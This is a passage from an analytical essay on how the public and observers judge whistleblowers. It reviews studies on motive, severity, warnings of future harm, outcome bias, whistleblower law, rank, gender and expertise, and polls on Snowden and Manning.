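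The selection of cases could also raise the figure. The sample includes only famous whistleblowers whose disclosures succeeded, and people may be less likely to remember or celebrate those with obviously selfish motives.

Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010). The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they had filed lawsuits that could pay them. The study avoids the bias toward famous cases, but it also relies on whistleblowers' own accounts, and people seeking a large payment have even more reason to stress their principles.

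Both studies make it unlikely that most whistleblowers are mere mercenaries, but they do not show that most are selfless. Beri and Baker could confirm moral concern as the only motive in just 7% of their cases, and the true share was at most 37%. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 26 had a moral motive and ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. Some of the grudges may have begun when an employer ignored or punished an earlier report. If a whistleblower hated her boss or wanted a reward, that was a real motive, but observers would be wrong to assume from it that she had no moral one.

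## Past wrongdoing, severity and warnings of future harm

In the hospital story that Brotzeller and colleagues wrote and Wu and Shi reused, Dr Schmitt has already billed the insurer for services that nobody provided. Readers may wonder why Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, but they have no reason to doubt that the wrongdoing happened. Other whistleblowers give a prospective warning, a disclosure about harm that may happen. An engineer might warn that a bridge could collapse, or an employee of an AI company might warn that its next model could be dangerous. Observers then have to judge whether the danger is real as well as judging the whistleblower.

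### How severity affects support

People are more likely to report serious wrongdoing than minor wrongdoing, according to studies cited by Fischer and colleagues. *Blowing The Whistle*, an official report on surveys of US federal employees, found that employees deciding whether to report cared more about saving lives than about any punishment or reward they might receive. The employees were describing their own priorities, so they may have slightly overstated their concern for saving lives.

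Jonathan West, a political scientist at the University of Miami, and three colleagues used several experiments in a nationally representative US survey to study how severity affects the public's view of whistleblowing. The experiments varied the severity of wrongdoing in a public-sector workplace and the costs and benefits of reporting it. Their paper, *"Times Up"? The influence of severity and costs/benefits on perceptions of whistleblowing*, is listed in West's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021).

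Respondents generally supported public employees who exposed wrongdoing. The strength of their support depended on the severity of the wrongdoing and on the benefits and drawbacks of exposing it. Support was relatively low for reporting some forms of sexual harassment, such as a supervisor touching an employee's lower back.

Respondents may simply have considered this a minor offense, but it is also ambiguous. The supervisor can say he was guiding someone through a door, whereas a forged invoice is harder to explain away. Severity may therefore affect support partly because serious wrongs are often easier to recognize as wrong. An experiment could separate severity from clarity by including a wrong that is minor but unmistakable, such as stealing $20 from petty cash.

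The effect of risk to the whistleblower is harder to interpret. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on whistleblowing intentions, lists 15 studies in which people were less willing to report when they risked losing money or their job. Observers may weigh the same risks on a whistleblower's behalf. A respondent who hesitates to support a disclosure that would end a clerk's career may be concerned for the clerk, and might admire her more if she went ahead. Greater risk could therefore reduce support for a disclosure while increasing admiration for the person who makes it.

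### What a completed wrong gives an observer

Whistleblowers are usually easier to judge when the wrongdoing has already happened. There is often a victim, such as a patient who received the wrong drug. Someone has broken a rule, so observers do not have to decide for themselves whether the conduct was acceptable. They may have a document, such as an invoice or an email, and so not need to rely on the whistleblower's word. There is also a culprit, and observers think more highly of the whistleblower for exposing him if he looks worse.

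The cases that Beri and Baker studied mostly fit this description. The most common wrongdoing was fraud (23%), followed by safety violations (20%). At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what the researchers call complete knowledge, meaning they knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing but not necessarily every detail. Nobody can know that much about an accident that has not happened yet. But these were all well-known cases, so the pattern may partly reflect which disclosures become famous.

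Past wrongdoing and future harm often go together. In 80% of these cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and where it had a known end date, it had typically lasted about three years. Exposing a fraud of this kind is persuasive because past invoices prove it, and it also prevents further ones. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, a blog post on business ethics, argues that whistleblowing always involves at least a declared intention to prevent something bad. On that view, a prospective warning is unusual because the whistleblower can point only to future harm.

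Someone who warns of future harm can rarely point to a victim, and she may not be able to name a broken rule either, since regulators often write rules only after an accident. Any documents she has, such as an internal estimate of the risk, record opinions about the future. There may be no obvious culprit if the managers sincerely believe that the product is safe. Observers have to trust that she understands the technology, that she has not exaggerated or omitted inconvenient evidence, and that the organization would not have dealt with the danger anyway.

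Evidence also affects whether people report wrongdoing. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research by Miceli and her team, who suggest that access to evidence makes people feel more responsible for acting and think that reporting is more likely to stop the wrongdoing. If so, employees who can only predict harm may often say nothing, and the public never gets to judge them.

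The philosopher Richard De George, whose criteria Ethics Sage summarizes, argues that an employee's duty to blow the whistle depends partly on her evidence. He says she may go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the internal channels. She has a duty to do so only if she also has documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will work. An engineer with a worrying calculation could easily meet the first three conditions but lack that evidence. She could then go public but would have no duty to, so observers who agree with De George could not blame her for staying silent.

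People who cannot check a warning may judge it partly by what the person giving it stands to lose. Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, a plan for a survey experiment, argues that harsh punishments can encourage honest disclosures where nobody can verify the claims, because someone who faces prison for speaking out probably would not do it for a claim she had made up. By the same logic, an engineer who resigns over a danger is more believable than one who mentions it at a conference. However, her resignation is evidence only that she believes the warning, and she may still have miscalculated.

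An organization can respond to a warning that is hard to check by attacking the person who gave it. In 2020 Rick Bright, a US health official, suggested that the government fully evaluate the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump had promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, before endorsing it. PEER, an American group that defends public employees who speak out, comments that most people in his position would have considered this part of their job, not whistleblowing. The health department then issued a rare public statement about a staff matter, saying it was "deeply disappointed" that he had not shown up to work. People who could not assess the evidence on the drug could still form an opinion about an official who was supposedly absent from work.

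### The same engineer in two versions

No published experiment seems to compare how people judge a whistleblower who exposes past wrongdoing with how they judge one who warns of future harm. Any claim that the public treats them differently is therefore an inference, but an example makes it easier to see where a difference could come from. Suppose an engineer at a cable car company tells a regulator about a problem with an emergency brake:

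| | Falsified test | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What she reports | The brake failed its test, and a manager recorded a pass | The brake passed every required test, but she estimates a 10% chance of an accident in the next year |
| Broken rule | The ban on false safety records | None |
| Document | The original test result and the altered one | Her own calculation |
| Culprit | The manager | Nobody in particular |
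| Injured victim | None yet | None yet |
| Company's likely reply | It was a clerical error | Our other engineers disagree |
| How to settle it | Compare the two records | Commission another analysis, or wait |

Nobody has been hurt in either version, but in the first the manager has already lied, so a wrong can be complete before any harm occurs. Observers need no engineering knowledge to understand the lie. It also suggests that he knew about the problem, which makes it hard for the company to claim an honest disagreement. In the second version, observers have to choose between experts, and the company probably employs more of them than the engineer can find to support her.

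The second brake may still be more dangerous. The falsified record does not show how likely the first brake is to fail in use, and that brake might pass a repeat test. If observers react mainly to the lie, they will be angrier about the first brake and more grateful to the engineer who reported it, even if the second puts passengers at greater risk.

People may also see different motives in the two versions, with the report of a forged record looking like a matter of principle and the warning of an accident looking more like concern for passengers. In Brotzeller and colleagues' studies, a perceived sense of duty was more closely tied to ratings of character than any other motive. If that carried over to warnings, good intentions would do less to improve people's view of the engineer who warned of an accident. But she has not accused a colleague of anything, so people would have less reason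 to suspect malice or feel that she had betrayed someone, which could cancel out the difference.

An experiment could test this by separately varying whether someone broke a rule and whether an accident has already happened. The story should present the 10% figure as the engineer's claim and include the company's denial. If the narrator stated the figure as fact, participants would not have to decide whether to believe the engineer, and that decision is the main difficulty with a real warning.

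### Judging a warning by what happens next

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to students decisions that other people had made under uncertainty about medical treatment or gambles, and told them the results. The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the result gave them no reason to judge the decision differently. They still rated decisions more favorably when the results were good.

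The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom judged both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people, using a different, preregistered design, and again found the bias.

Neither study involved whistleblowers, but the bias could easily affect how people judge them. An engineer who correctly estimates a 10% chance of an accident will look wrong nine times out of ten, when no accident happens. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather in January 1986 because he worried that the rockets' rubber seals would fail. His managers overruled him, the seals failed, and seven astronauts died. His advice would have been just as sound if the seals had held, but few people would know his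 name.

It isn't always a mistake to take the outcome into account. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments had the same information as the person who made the decision, but the public usually doesn't know how big a risk was, so the outcome is evidence about it. Suppose an observer is undecided between the cable car engineer, who puts the chance of an accident in the next year at 10%, and the company, which puts it at 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, an accident should raise the observer's confidence in the engineer from 50% to 99%. A year without one should lower it only to 47%:

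0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

After five years without an accident, the observer should still be 37% confident that the engineer was right. Someone who calls her an alarmist after one year without an accident is treating very weak evidence as proof. Admirers can also infer too much from an accident, which justifies 99% confidence in her estimate but is not evidence about her motives.

A warning is even harder to judge when people act on it. If the company replaces the brake and no accident follows, the engineer may have saved lives or may have cost the company a lot of money for nothing. The lack of an accident doesn't show which, but tests on the old brake could still vindicate her if they found a serious defect.

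False alarms cause different harms in the two versions. If an investigation finds that the manager never altered the test, he has been falsely accused, and observers may reasonably think worse of the engineer if she was careless. If the brake turns out to be safe, the company has lost money on an unnecessary replacement, but she has not wronged anyone in the same way. People might therefore forgive a mistaken warning more readily, though they might also ignore the next one.

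Whistleblower awards from US financial regulators depend on a penalty, so an employee who stops a fraud before it starts will usually receive nothing. *Making crime pay*, a study that combined two experiments with interviews, suggests that managers who know about these awards may delay reporting until a fraud is large enough to qualify. A manager who waited would have stronger evidence of a more serious fraud, and could impress the public more than one who spoke up early, unless people found out about the delay.

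### Reasonable belief in law

The US Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who have no proof that anyone broke the law. It covers employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a violation of any law, rule or regulation, or of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

Reasonable belief is an objective standard. Judges ask whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. If the cable car engineer worked for the government, she would not lose protection just because the manager turned out to have an innocent explanation or the brake never failed. Judges are supposed to assess her belief by the information she had at the time, which people affected by outcome bias fail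 to do.

The act still makes warnings of future harm harder to protect than reports of illegality. The engineer who found the falsified test only has to point to a rule that she reasonably believes the manager broke, while the one who calculated a probability has to show that the danger is substantial and specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers had lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk, and she eventually won the job back.

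These criteria favor an engineer who warns that a particular brake may fail this winter over a scientist who warns that a new technology could cause a disaster within 20 years, even if the disaster would do much more harm. Bills to protect AI whistleblowers face the same difficulty, because a system can be dangerous before any law forbids it.

British law explicitly covers future danger. The Employment Rights Act 1996 applies to information that a worker reasonably believes tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", provided she also reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about possible future breaches of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. An accident with a 10% chance would not meet that standard. But the engineer could reply that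 passengers relying on a brake with a 10% chance of failing are in danger now, even if no accident ever happens.

Someone who falls outside these laws can still be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide mainly for US federal employees, does not restrict the term to people with legal rights against retaliation. A court ruling that a warning was too vague to deserve protection does not settle whether the person who gave it was mistaken, let alone whether she acted in good faith.

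## The whistleblower's rank, gender and expertise

Psychologists who study persuasion usually divide source credibility into two judgments, whether the speaker knows the facts and whether she is honest about them. When an engineer warns about a cable car's brake, for example, an observer may trust her mathematics but suspect her of exaggerating. If the warning comes from a frightened ticket inspector, the observer may find him completely sincere but doubt that he understands brakes.

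High rank can make a whistleblower seem better informed but less honest. Suppose a chief financial officer and an accounts clerk each report that their company has invented sales. The CFO has seen all the accounts, so she probably knows. But observers may ask why she signed them, or whether she wants the chief executive's job. The clerk has less to answer for, but the company can say that he saw a few odd invoices and misunderstood them. Technical skill makes it more likely that a whistleblower knows, but isn't evidence of honesty.

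### Power and credibility

Near and Miceli based their 1985 model of whistleblowing partly on theories of power. Since a whistleblower cannot stop the wrongdoing herself, she needs informal power, such as credibility, to persuade someone who can. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), they asked what helps whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped, and complained that there was hardly any research on the question.

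People can earn credibility through their past conduct as well as through evidence for a particular claim. *Reject or Protect?*, a set of six studies on reports of workplace abuse, compares the two. In one experiment, 499 people heard a recording of a woman saying that another participant in an online group task had been offensive to her. They rated the case's priority from 1 to 5, knowing that a higher rating made punishment more likely.

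The average priority was 3.17 when no witness confirmed the whistleblower's account and nobody had been able to check her two earlier reports. A confirming witness alone raised it to 3.95, as did accurate earlier reports alone, and the two together raised it to 4.19. Most members of the public have never heard of a whistleblower before she comes forward, so a good record can rarely help her with them.

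A professional role may also help. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* covers three sets of studies, including one on people whose jobs require them to report wrongdoing. Whistleblowing laws did not seem to improve how organizations responded, but organizations' own procedures had more positive effects for both sides. An internal auditor is trained to recognize fraud and has a duty to report it, so observers have less reason to suspect her of a grudge. They may also see less courage in her report because it is part of her job.

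### Why rank protects people who object

People seem to resent senior people less than junior ones for making a moral objection. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) argue in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* that this is because people expect leaders to take a stand and subordinates to go along, and see those who meet these expectations as warmer.

In the first experiment, 239 working adults recalled a time when a coworker behaved unethically, most often by stealing, and they did nothing. They then rated another coworker who had either objected or also done nothing. The researchers randomly assigned them to recall someone with a lot of formal authority or none.

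In the second experiment, 186 people chose a hotel manager from three candidates whose profiles made the white man look clearly the best. They then rated someone who had supposedly made the same choice or had refused because the task was biased. In the third, 134 students worked on a business case about handmade rugs. A supposed teammate, either the team's leader or an ordinary member, completed the work or refused because children might have made the rugs.

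The table shows how warm participants found this person on a seven-point scale:

| | Low rank, went along | Low rank, objected | High rank, went along | High rank, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled coworker | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Rug case | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

Objecting made senior people look warmer only in the first experiment. In the other two, it made everyone look colder, but senior people less so. Participants in the hiring experiment also rated how likely they would be to insult, pressure or otherwise punish the person at work. Objecting raised this rating from 1.42 to 1.85 out of 7 for a junior person and made no significant difference for a senior one. Even 1.85 is low, so few participants expected to punish anyone.

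The result for junior coworkers in the first experiment is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for how well participants already got on with the person they recalled. The pattern in the other two experiments is clearer, but an objection in the rug case could have cost participants the $50 promised to each member of the best team. Some of their coldness toward the objector may have been annoyance about the money.

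These experiments are better evidence about colleagues than about the public, because all the participants analyzed had gone along with the questionable conduct themselves, unlike most people who read about a whistleblower in a newspaper. The experiments also measured warmth, which is different from credibility. A student might dislike the teammate who refused to work on the rug case and still believe that children had made the rugs.

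These experiments don't test whether high rank makes a whistleblower look complicit. The senior people in the second and third experiments had no responsibility for the biased task or the rugs. The protection that rank gave them may not extend to a finance chief who reports false accounts that she signed.

### Rank protects women less than men

In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, Kundro and Rothbard compared senior men with senior women and found that power protected men who raised moral objections more than it protected women. They drew on four studies, including one that used existing survey data on 33,715 people. Wellman and colleagues did not make this comparison, and 62% of the coworkers recalled in their first experiment were men.

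Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that people retaliated against powerful women who objected because of doubts about their self-control, not their warmth. People were more likely to think that a powerful woman who objected had acted on impulse, without considering the alternatives. They associated low self-control with selfishness, so her objection looked like an attempt to impose her own morality on the group. Women retaliated against her as much as men did.

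One of the experiments tested a remedy. Participants developed ideas with an artificial teammate called Kevin or Kate, who had either high or average power. The teammate refused to continue because looking up ideas online could lead to plagiarism. In one version, the teammate only called this a serious moral issue. In the other, the teammate explained that it could harm the platform and get its workers into trouble. The researchers then checked whether participants thanked the teammate or responded with abuse, as one did by calling the teammate a "petulant little child".

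Explaining the harm to the organization reduced hostile replies. Only powerful men could omit the explanation without facing more retaliation. The version with the explanation was also longer and gave more reasons, so participants may have responded to the detail rather than to the concern for the organization. Someone who reads about a whistleblower in a newspaper may not care about the organization's interests, and might even distrust a whistleblower who stresses them.

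### Gender and uncorroborated reports

*Reject or Protect?* provides the most detailed evidence on whether people act on women's reports. The researchers first analyzed 2016 survey answers from 2,469 US federal employees who had reported abusive behavior such as shouting, sabotage or malicious rumors. Women said that someone had taken action against the abuser in an estimated 23% of cases, compared with 27% for men. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for pay and supervisory rank, so women's more junior jobs do not seem to fully explain it. But a survey cannot rule out that men and women reported incidents of different seriousness.

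Four experiments held the incident constant. In two, participants heard Michael or Sabrina, both computer-generated voices reading the same words, complain about an offensive teammate, and gave the case a priority from 1 to 5. In the other two, participants read about employees who reported abuse at work, and estimated from 1 to 5 how likely the people receiving the report were to take it seriously. The researchers also varied whether a witness or a recording backed up the report:

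| Evidence, and number of participants | No corroboration: woman | No corroboration: man | Corroboration: woman | Corroboration: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness (493) | 3.49 | 3.76 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
| Chat log (493) | 3.23 | 3.48 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Several coworkers (450) | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Video (1,000) | 2.48 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 3.57 |

Women did significantly worse than men in all four experiments when there was no corroboration, but there was no significant difference in any experiment when there was. Corroboration also mattered much more than gender. A saved chat log raised the priority of Sabrina's complaint by 1.14 points, while the gap between her complaint and Michael's without the log was 0.25 points.

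In the experiment with the video, participants found the women less credible when nothing backed up their reports, and this statistically accounted for much of the gap. However, the researchers combined "inaccurate", "untrustworthy" and "not believable" into one score, so their results cannot show whether participants thought the women were mistaken or dishonest.

Another weakness of the last two experiments in the table is that participants predicted how other people would react. Someone who had seen managers ignore women's complaints might give a woman a low score without doubting her. The two experiments with recordings found smaller gaps, and they avoid this problem because participants set the priority themselves.

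The people in these experiments all reported abuse they had suffered themselves. The researchers attribute the gap partly to a belief that women exaggerate mistreatment, which may not affect how people judge a woman who reports forged invoices. If the pattern does extend to other disclosures, it should hurt women most when they warn of something that has not happened yet, such as an accident, because no video can confirm it.

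### When gender makes no difference, or favors women

Experiments closer to ordinary whistleblowing do not show the same disadvantage. Heumann and colleagues found that an employee's gender made no significant difference. In *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure*, people read a news story whose source was a male or female whistleblower or official. They found women more trustworthy in nearly all conditions. The findings are preliminary, but of these experiments, this one is closest to how the public usually encounters whistleblowers.

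Brotzeller and colleagues randomly varied whether Dr Bauer was a man or a woman. They do not report whether this affected the ratings, but they found that male and female participants judged Bauer's character similarly. The data are public, so it would be easy to test whether Bauer's gender matters when the story presents the fraud as fact. The sample of 742 should be large enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points on the six-point scale.

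Even when the public finds them credible, women who report wrongdoing may face more retaliation from their managers than men do. Rehg and colleagues found that women perceived more retaliation than men. Their survey covered 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian military unit, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

Race could also affect these judgments. Kenny and Batishcheva (2025) argue that whistleblowing research has neglected how race, class and gender affect whether people believe a disclosure. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Race Influences and Amplifies Backlash Against Outspoken Women* describes research on outspoken women in general, including Anita Hill and Christine Blasey Ford, who each accused a US Supreme Court nominee of sexual misconduct. Lowery, one of the researchers, says that people expect women of their own race to behave as they think women should,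 and punish those who do not. In the federal survey, an employee's race did not significantly affect whether anyone acted on a report, but the survey did not compare how observers of different races reacted.

### Relevant and adjacent expertise

There is much less evidence on technical expertise. Wellman and colleagues included a version of their hiring experiment in which the person who refused had power based on expertise instead of formal authority. They report in a footnote that the results were similar to those for rank but weaker. Expertise may therefore make people slightly less hostile to an objector, but the experiment did not test whether people found an expert more believable.

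No published experiment on whistleblowers seems to test whether people can tell relevant expertise from expertise in a related field. A headline about a "cable car company engineer" might refer to someone who designs brakes or someone who maintains the ticketing software. Both sound qualified to most readers, and the company will point out the difference only if it helps its case.

The relevant expertise also depends on the claim. A secretary who knows nothing about engineering can credibly report that she saw her manager change a failed brake test to a pass, but not that the brake has a 10% chance of failing. Whistleblowers can also rely on other people's expertise by disclosing documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, did this with the company's research on teenagers, whereas Peiter Zatko drew on his own expertise when he criticized Twitter's security, having been its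 head of security.

### When experts in one organization disagree

Nobody seems to have tested how the public responds when a whistleblower and the experts who contradict her work for the same organization, but a calculation shows why one dissenter may be weak evidence. Suppose 100 engineers examine a brake that is actually safe, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. The chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is:

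1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

With only five engineers, the chance that at least one is sincerely wrong about a danger is about 23%. A large company will therefore nearly always have such a person, and she has more reason to go public than her colleagues. Observers who consider only whether she is honest and qualified will miss this.

Counting the other 99 engineers as 99 votes for safety would be just as wrong. Many may never have examined the brake closely, and some may share her concern but fear for their jobs. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they studied the problem independently and could disagree without being punished. Observers rarely know whether either condition holds, so an experiment could vary both and test whether people take them into account.

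Colleagues who agree with a whistleblower may support her only anonymously, which makes it harder to judge their expertise. In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, investigators judged anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When the investigator and the whistleblower could exchange messages, there was no significant difference. An anonymous engineer can show her expertise by answering questions, but newspaper readers cannot question her and have to trust the journalist who did.

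## Polls on Snowden and Manning, and the effect of wording

Unlike the participants who read about Dr Bauer, Americans who answered polls about Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning had to decide for themselves whether there was any wrongdoing to expose. Many had not followed the cases closely.

Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about the agency's phone and internet surveillance. The *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed the programs in June 2013. Prosecutors charged him that month, and Russia later gave him asylum.

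Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent thousands of secret military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison in August 2013. The next day she announced that she was a woman and wanted to be called Chelsea instead of Bradley. President Barack Obama later cut the sentence to the nearly seven years she had already served, according to *Obama commutes Chelsea Manning's prison sentence* (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

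Both cases were disclosures to the press, the route that did the most damage to people's opinion of Dr Bauer.

### Whistle-blower, hero or patriot

Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013) describes a poll that asked 2,014 registered voters whether Snowden was "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower". 55% chose whistle-blower and 34% chose traitor. Quinnipiac University (2013) repeated the question with 1,468 voters at the end of July and got the same percentages.

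Another polling company found far fewer admirers at about the same time, as the title of Rasmussen Reports' *11% Still Think Snowden A Hero, 32% A Traitor* (2013) indicates. The other 57% chose neither. Rasmussen Reports' *12% See NSA Leaker Snowden As Hero, 21% As Traitor* (2013), on the company's June poll, suggests what such people thought: 34% said Snowden fell somewhere in between, and 29% said it was too early to tell.

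At the end of July, the two companies found almost the same share of people who considered Snowden a traitor (34% and 32%), so Quinnipiac's forced choice doesn't seem to have pushed many undecided people into condemning him. People with mixed but fairly favorable views probably picked "whistle-blower" when they had to choose, and a middle option when one was offered. "Hero" is also much higher praise than "whistle-blower", so some of Quinnipiac's 55% might have rejected it even without a middle option. Because the polls differ in both the favorable term and the middle option, comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

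The middle option was still popular five years later. In Rasmussen Reports' *Five Years Later, Many Say Snowden is Neither Hero Nor Traitor* (2018), 14% of likely voters called him a hero, 29% called him a traitor and 48% put him somewhere in between. A year earlier, Rasmussen Reports' *53% Say Media Leaks Are Act of Treason* found that 53% of likely voters considered it treason to leak classified information to the media, while 30% disagreed. Perhaps people condemn leaking in general more readily than they condemn Snowden, but fewer might have called leaking treason if they had been offered a middle answer.

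Another difficulty with Quinnipiac's question is that "whistle-blower" and "traitor" are not opposites. Someone can believe both that Snowden exposed serious abuses and that he betrayed his country. "Patriot" is closer to the opposite of "traitor", and Reason's *Poll Finds Public Split on Whether Edward Snowden Is a Hero* (2013) describes a September poll that used it, in which 35% called him a patriot, 39% called him a traitor, and 16% had mixed opinions. Snowden had accepted asylum in Russia by then, which may have reduced his support, so the change of word may not explain the whole difference from Quinnipiac's results.

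Pollsters also asked about the leak rather than Snowden himself. In the earliest of these polls, TIME's *Support for Snowden—and His Prosecution* (2013), 54% said he had done a "good thing". A few days later, Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* found that 49% thought the leak served the public interest, while 44% thought the leak harmed it. In early July, Reason's *More Americans Now Think Edward Snowden Did The Wrong Thing* (2013) covered a HuffPost/YouGov poll in which 33% said he had done the right thing, 38% said the wrong thing, and 29% were unsure.

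The YouGov poll was published while Quinnipiac was still interviewing for its first poll. The large number of unsure respondents explains only part of the gap between the two. Among people who gave an opinion, 46% told YouGov that Snowden had done the right thing, while 62% told Quinnipiac that he was a whistle-blower.

Opinion remained divided. In a March 2014 HuffPost poll, 31% said the leak was "the right thing to do", 33% said it was "the wrong thing to do" and 36% were unsure. When YouGov (2016) and YouGov (2022) asked whether the leak was right or wrong, no answer reached 40% in either poll.

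The table compares the main questions. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | June 10–11, 2013 | 805 adults | Did Snowden do a "good thing"? | 54% yes, 30% no |
| Pew Research Center | June 12–16, 2013 | 1,512 adults | Did the leak serve or harm the public interest? | 49% served, 44% harmed |
| Rasmussen Reports | June 17–18, 2013 | 1,000 adults | Hero, traitor, in between, or too early to tell? | 12% hero, 21% traitor, 34% in between, 29% too early |
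| Quinnipiac University | June 28–July 8, 2013 | 2,014 registered voters | "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower?" | 55% whistle-blower, 34% traitor |
| HuffPost/YouGov, in Reason | Reported July 5, 2013 | US adults | Did he do the right or the wrong thing? | 33% right, 38% wrong, 29% unsure |
| Reason-Rupe, in Reason | September 4–8, 2013 | 1,013 adults | "traitor for leaking government secrets", or "patriot"? | 39% traitor, 35% patriot, 16% mixed |
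| HuffPost | March 26–28, 2014 | 1,000 adults | "the right thing to do" or "the wrong thing to do"? | 31% right, 33% wrong, 36% unsure |
| Rasmussen Reports | August 8–9, 2018 | 1,000 likely voters | Hero, traitor "who endangered lives and national security", or in between? | 14% hero, 29% traitor, 48% in between |
| YouGov | September 28, 2022 | 9,401 adults | "the right thing to do or the wrong thing to do?" | No answer above 39% |

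The polls also differed in how they described Snowden's conduct. Quinnipiac said he had "released information to the media", while YouGov in 2022 called it a "leak of top-secret information". Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2209041* (2022) told respondents that the leaks had revealed "numerous illegal global surveillance programs" before asking for their opinion. A respondent who accepts that description has little reason to doubt that Snowden exposed wrongdoing, which was one of the main points in dispute.

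Earlier questions in the same survey may also affect answers. In its first poll, Quinnipiac asked about Snowden immediately after asking whether the phone program intruded too much on Americans' privacy, which could have made people more sympathetic to him. But it had also just asked whether the program was necessary to keep Americans safe, which could have had the opposite effect.

### Approving of a leak and wanting a trial

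In TIME's poll, 54% approved of what Snowden had done, but 53% wanted the government to prosecute him and 28% did not. Pew found similar results, with 49% saying the leak served the public interest and 54% favoring a criminal case.

These totals give only a minimum for how many people held both views. Only 28% of TIME's respondents opposed prosecution, so at least 26% called the leak a good thing without opposing prosecution. Some of them may have been unsure about prosecution, but at least 7% of all respondents must have both approved of the leak and wanted Snowden prosecuted.

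A respondent can consistently approve of Snowden's disclosures and support prosecuting him. One may be glad to know that the government was collecting phone records but worry that, if Snowden goes unpunished, the next contractor will publish the names of undercover agents. Another may believe Snowden was justified but want a jury to decide. Both would answer a question about prosecution the same way as someone who wants him to spend his life in prison.

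People may also value the information but object to how it came out. In HuffPost's 2014 poll, 53% said the public had a right to know about the programs, but only 31% said Snowden was right to leak them. At least 22% believed in the public's right to know without endorsing the leak. Some may have wanted Snowden to complain to Congress or an inspector general first, but HuffPost did not ask about that. In the same poll, 45% favored prosecuting him, and more people opposed a pardon than supported one (43% to 35%).

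The public seems to hold sources to a stricter standard than journalists. In April 2019, YouGov's *A plurality (36%) of Americans support the prosecution of Julian Assange* found that 50% would allow the press to publish government secrets it had obtained through ordinary reporting, while 38% would not. Only about one in five opposed prosecuting the people who leak such secrets. People may object to the breach of loyalty, since the source promised to keep the secret and the journalist did not, but YouGov did not ask respondents for their reasons.

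Prosecution might make leakers more believable. Joseph planned to test this by telling some people about officials who went to prison for leaking, and others about failed prosecutions, such as that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. Both groups would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth. If the threat of prison increased trust, someone could support harsh laws because they deter false claims and still admire a leaker who broke them.

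### Less sympathy for Manning

Manning was less popular than Snowden. HuffPost's *Chelsea Manning Sentence* (2013) found that 21% approved of her decision to release the documents and 54% disapproved. In the HuffPost/YouGov poll on Snowden the month before, the two sides were only five points apart. Similarly, 49% told Pew that Snowden's leak served the public interest, compared with only 29% in December 2010 for WikiLeaks' release of diplomatic documents.

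Each comparison uses polls by the same organization that asked about similar things, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The polls don't establish the other causes, but one may be that Snowden's documents concerned surveillance that could affect ordinary Americans (54% of Pew's respondents thought the government had probably collected their own data), while Manning's mostly concerned wars and diplomacy abroad. Manning was also a serving soldier, which may have made her disclosure look more like a betrayal.

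Fear of harm may have contributed. In June 2013, Rasmussen Reports' *52% View WikiLeaks Suspect Bradley Manning As A Traitor* found that 62% of likely voters thought the leak had probably hurt national security. In late July, its *33% Still Favor Life in Prison for WikiLeaks Leaker Bradley Manning* put the figure at 59%.

The 52% who called Manning a traitor were offered "heroic whistleblower and political prisoner" as the alternative, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013). Neither answer would suit someone who thought Manning had exposed wrongdoing but deserved a fair trial and some punishment. The question also introduced the case as an accusation of "stealing".

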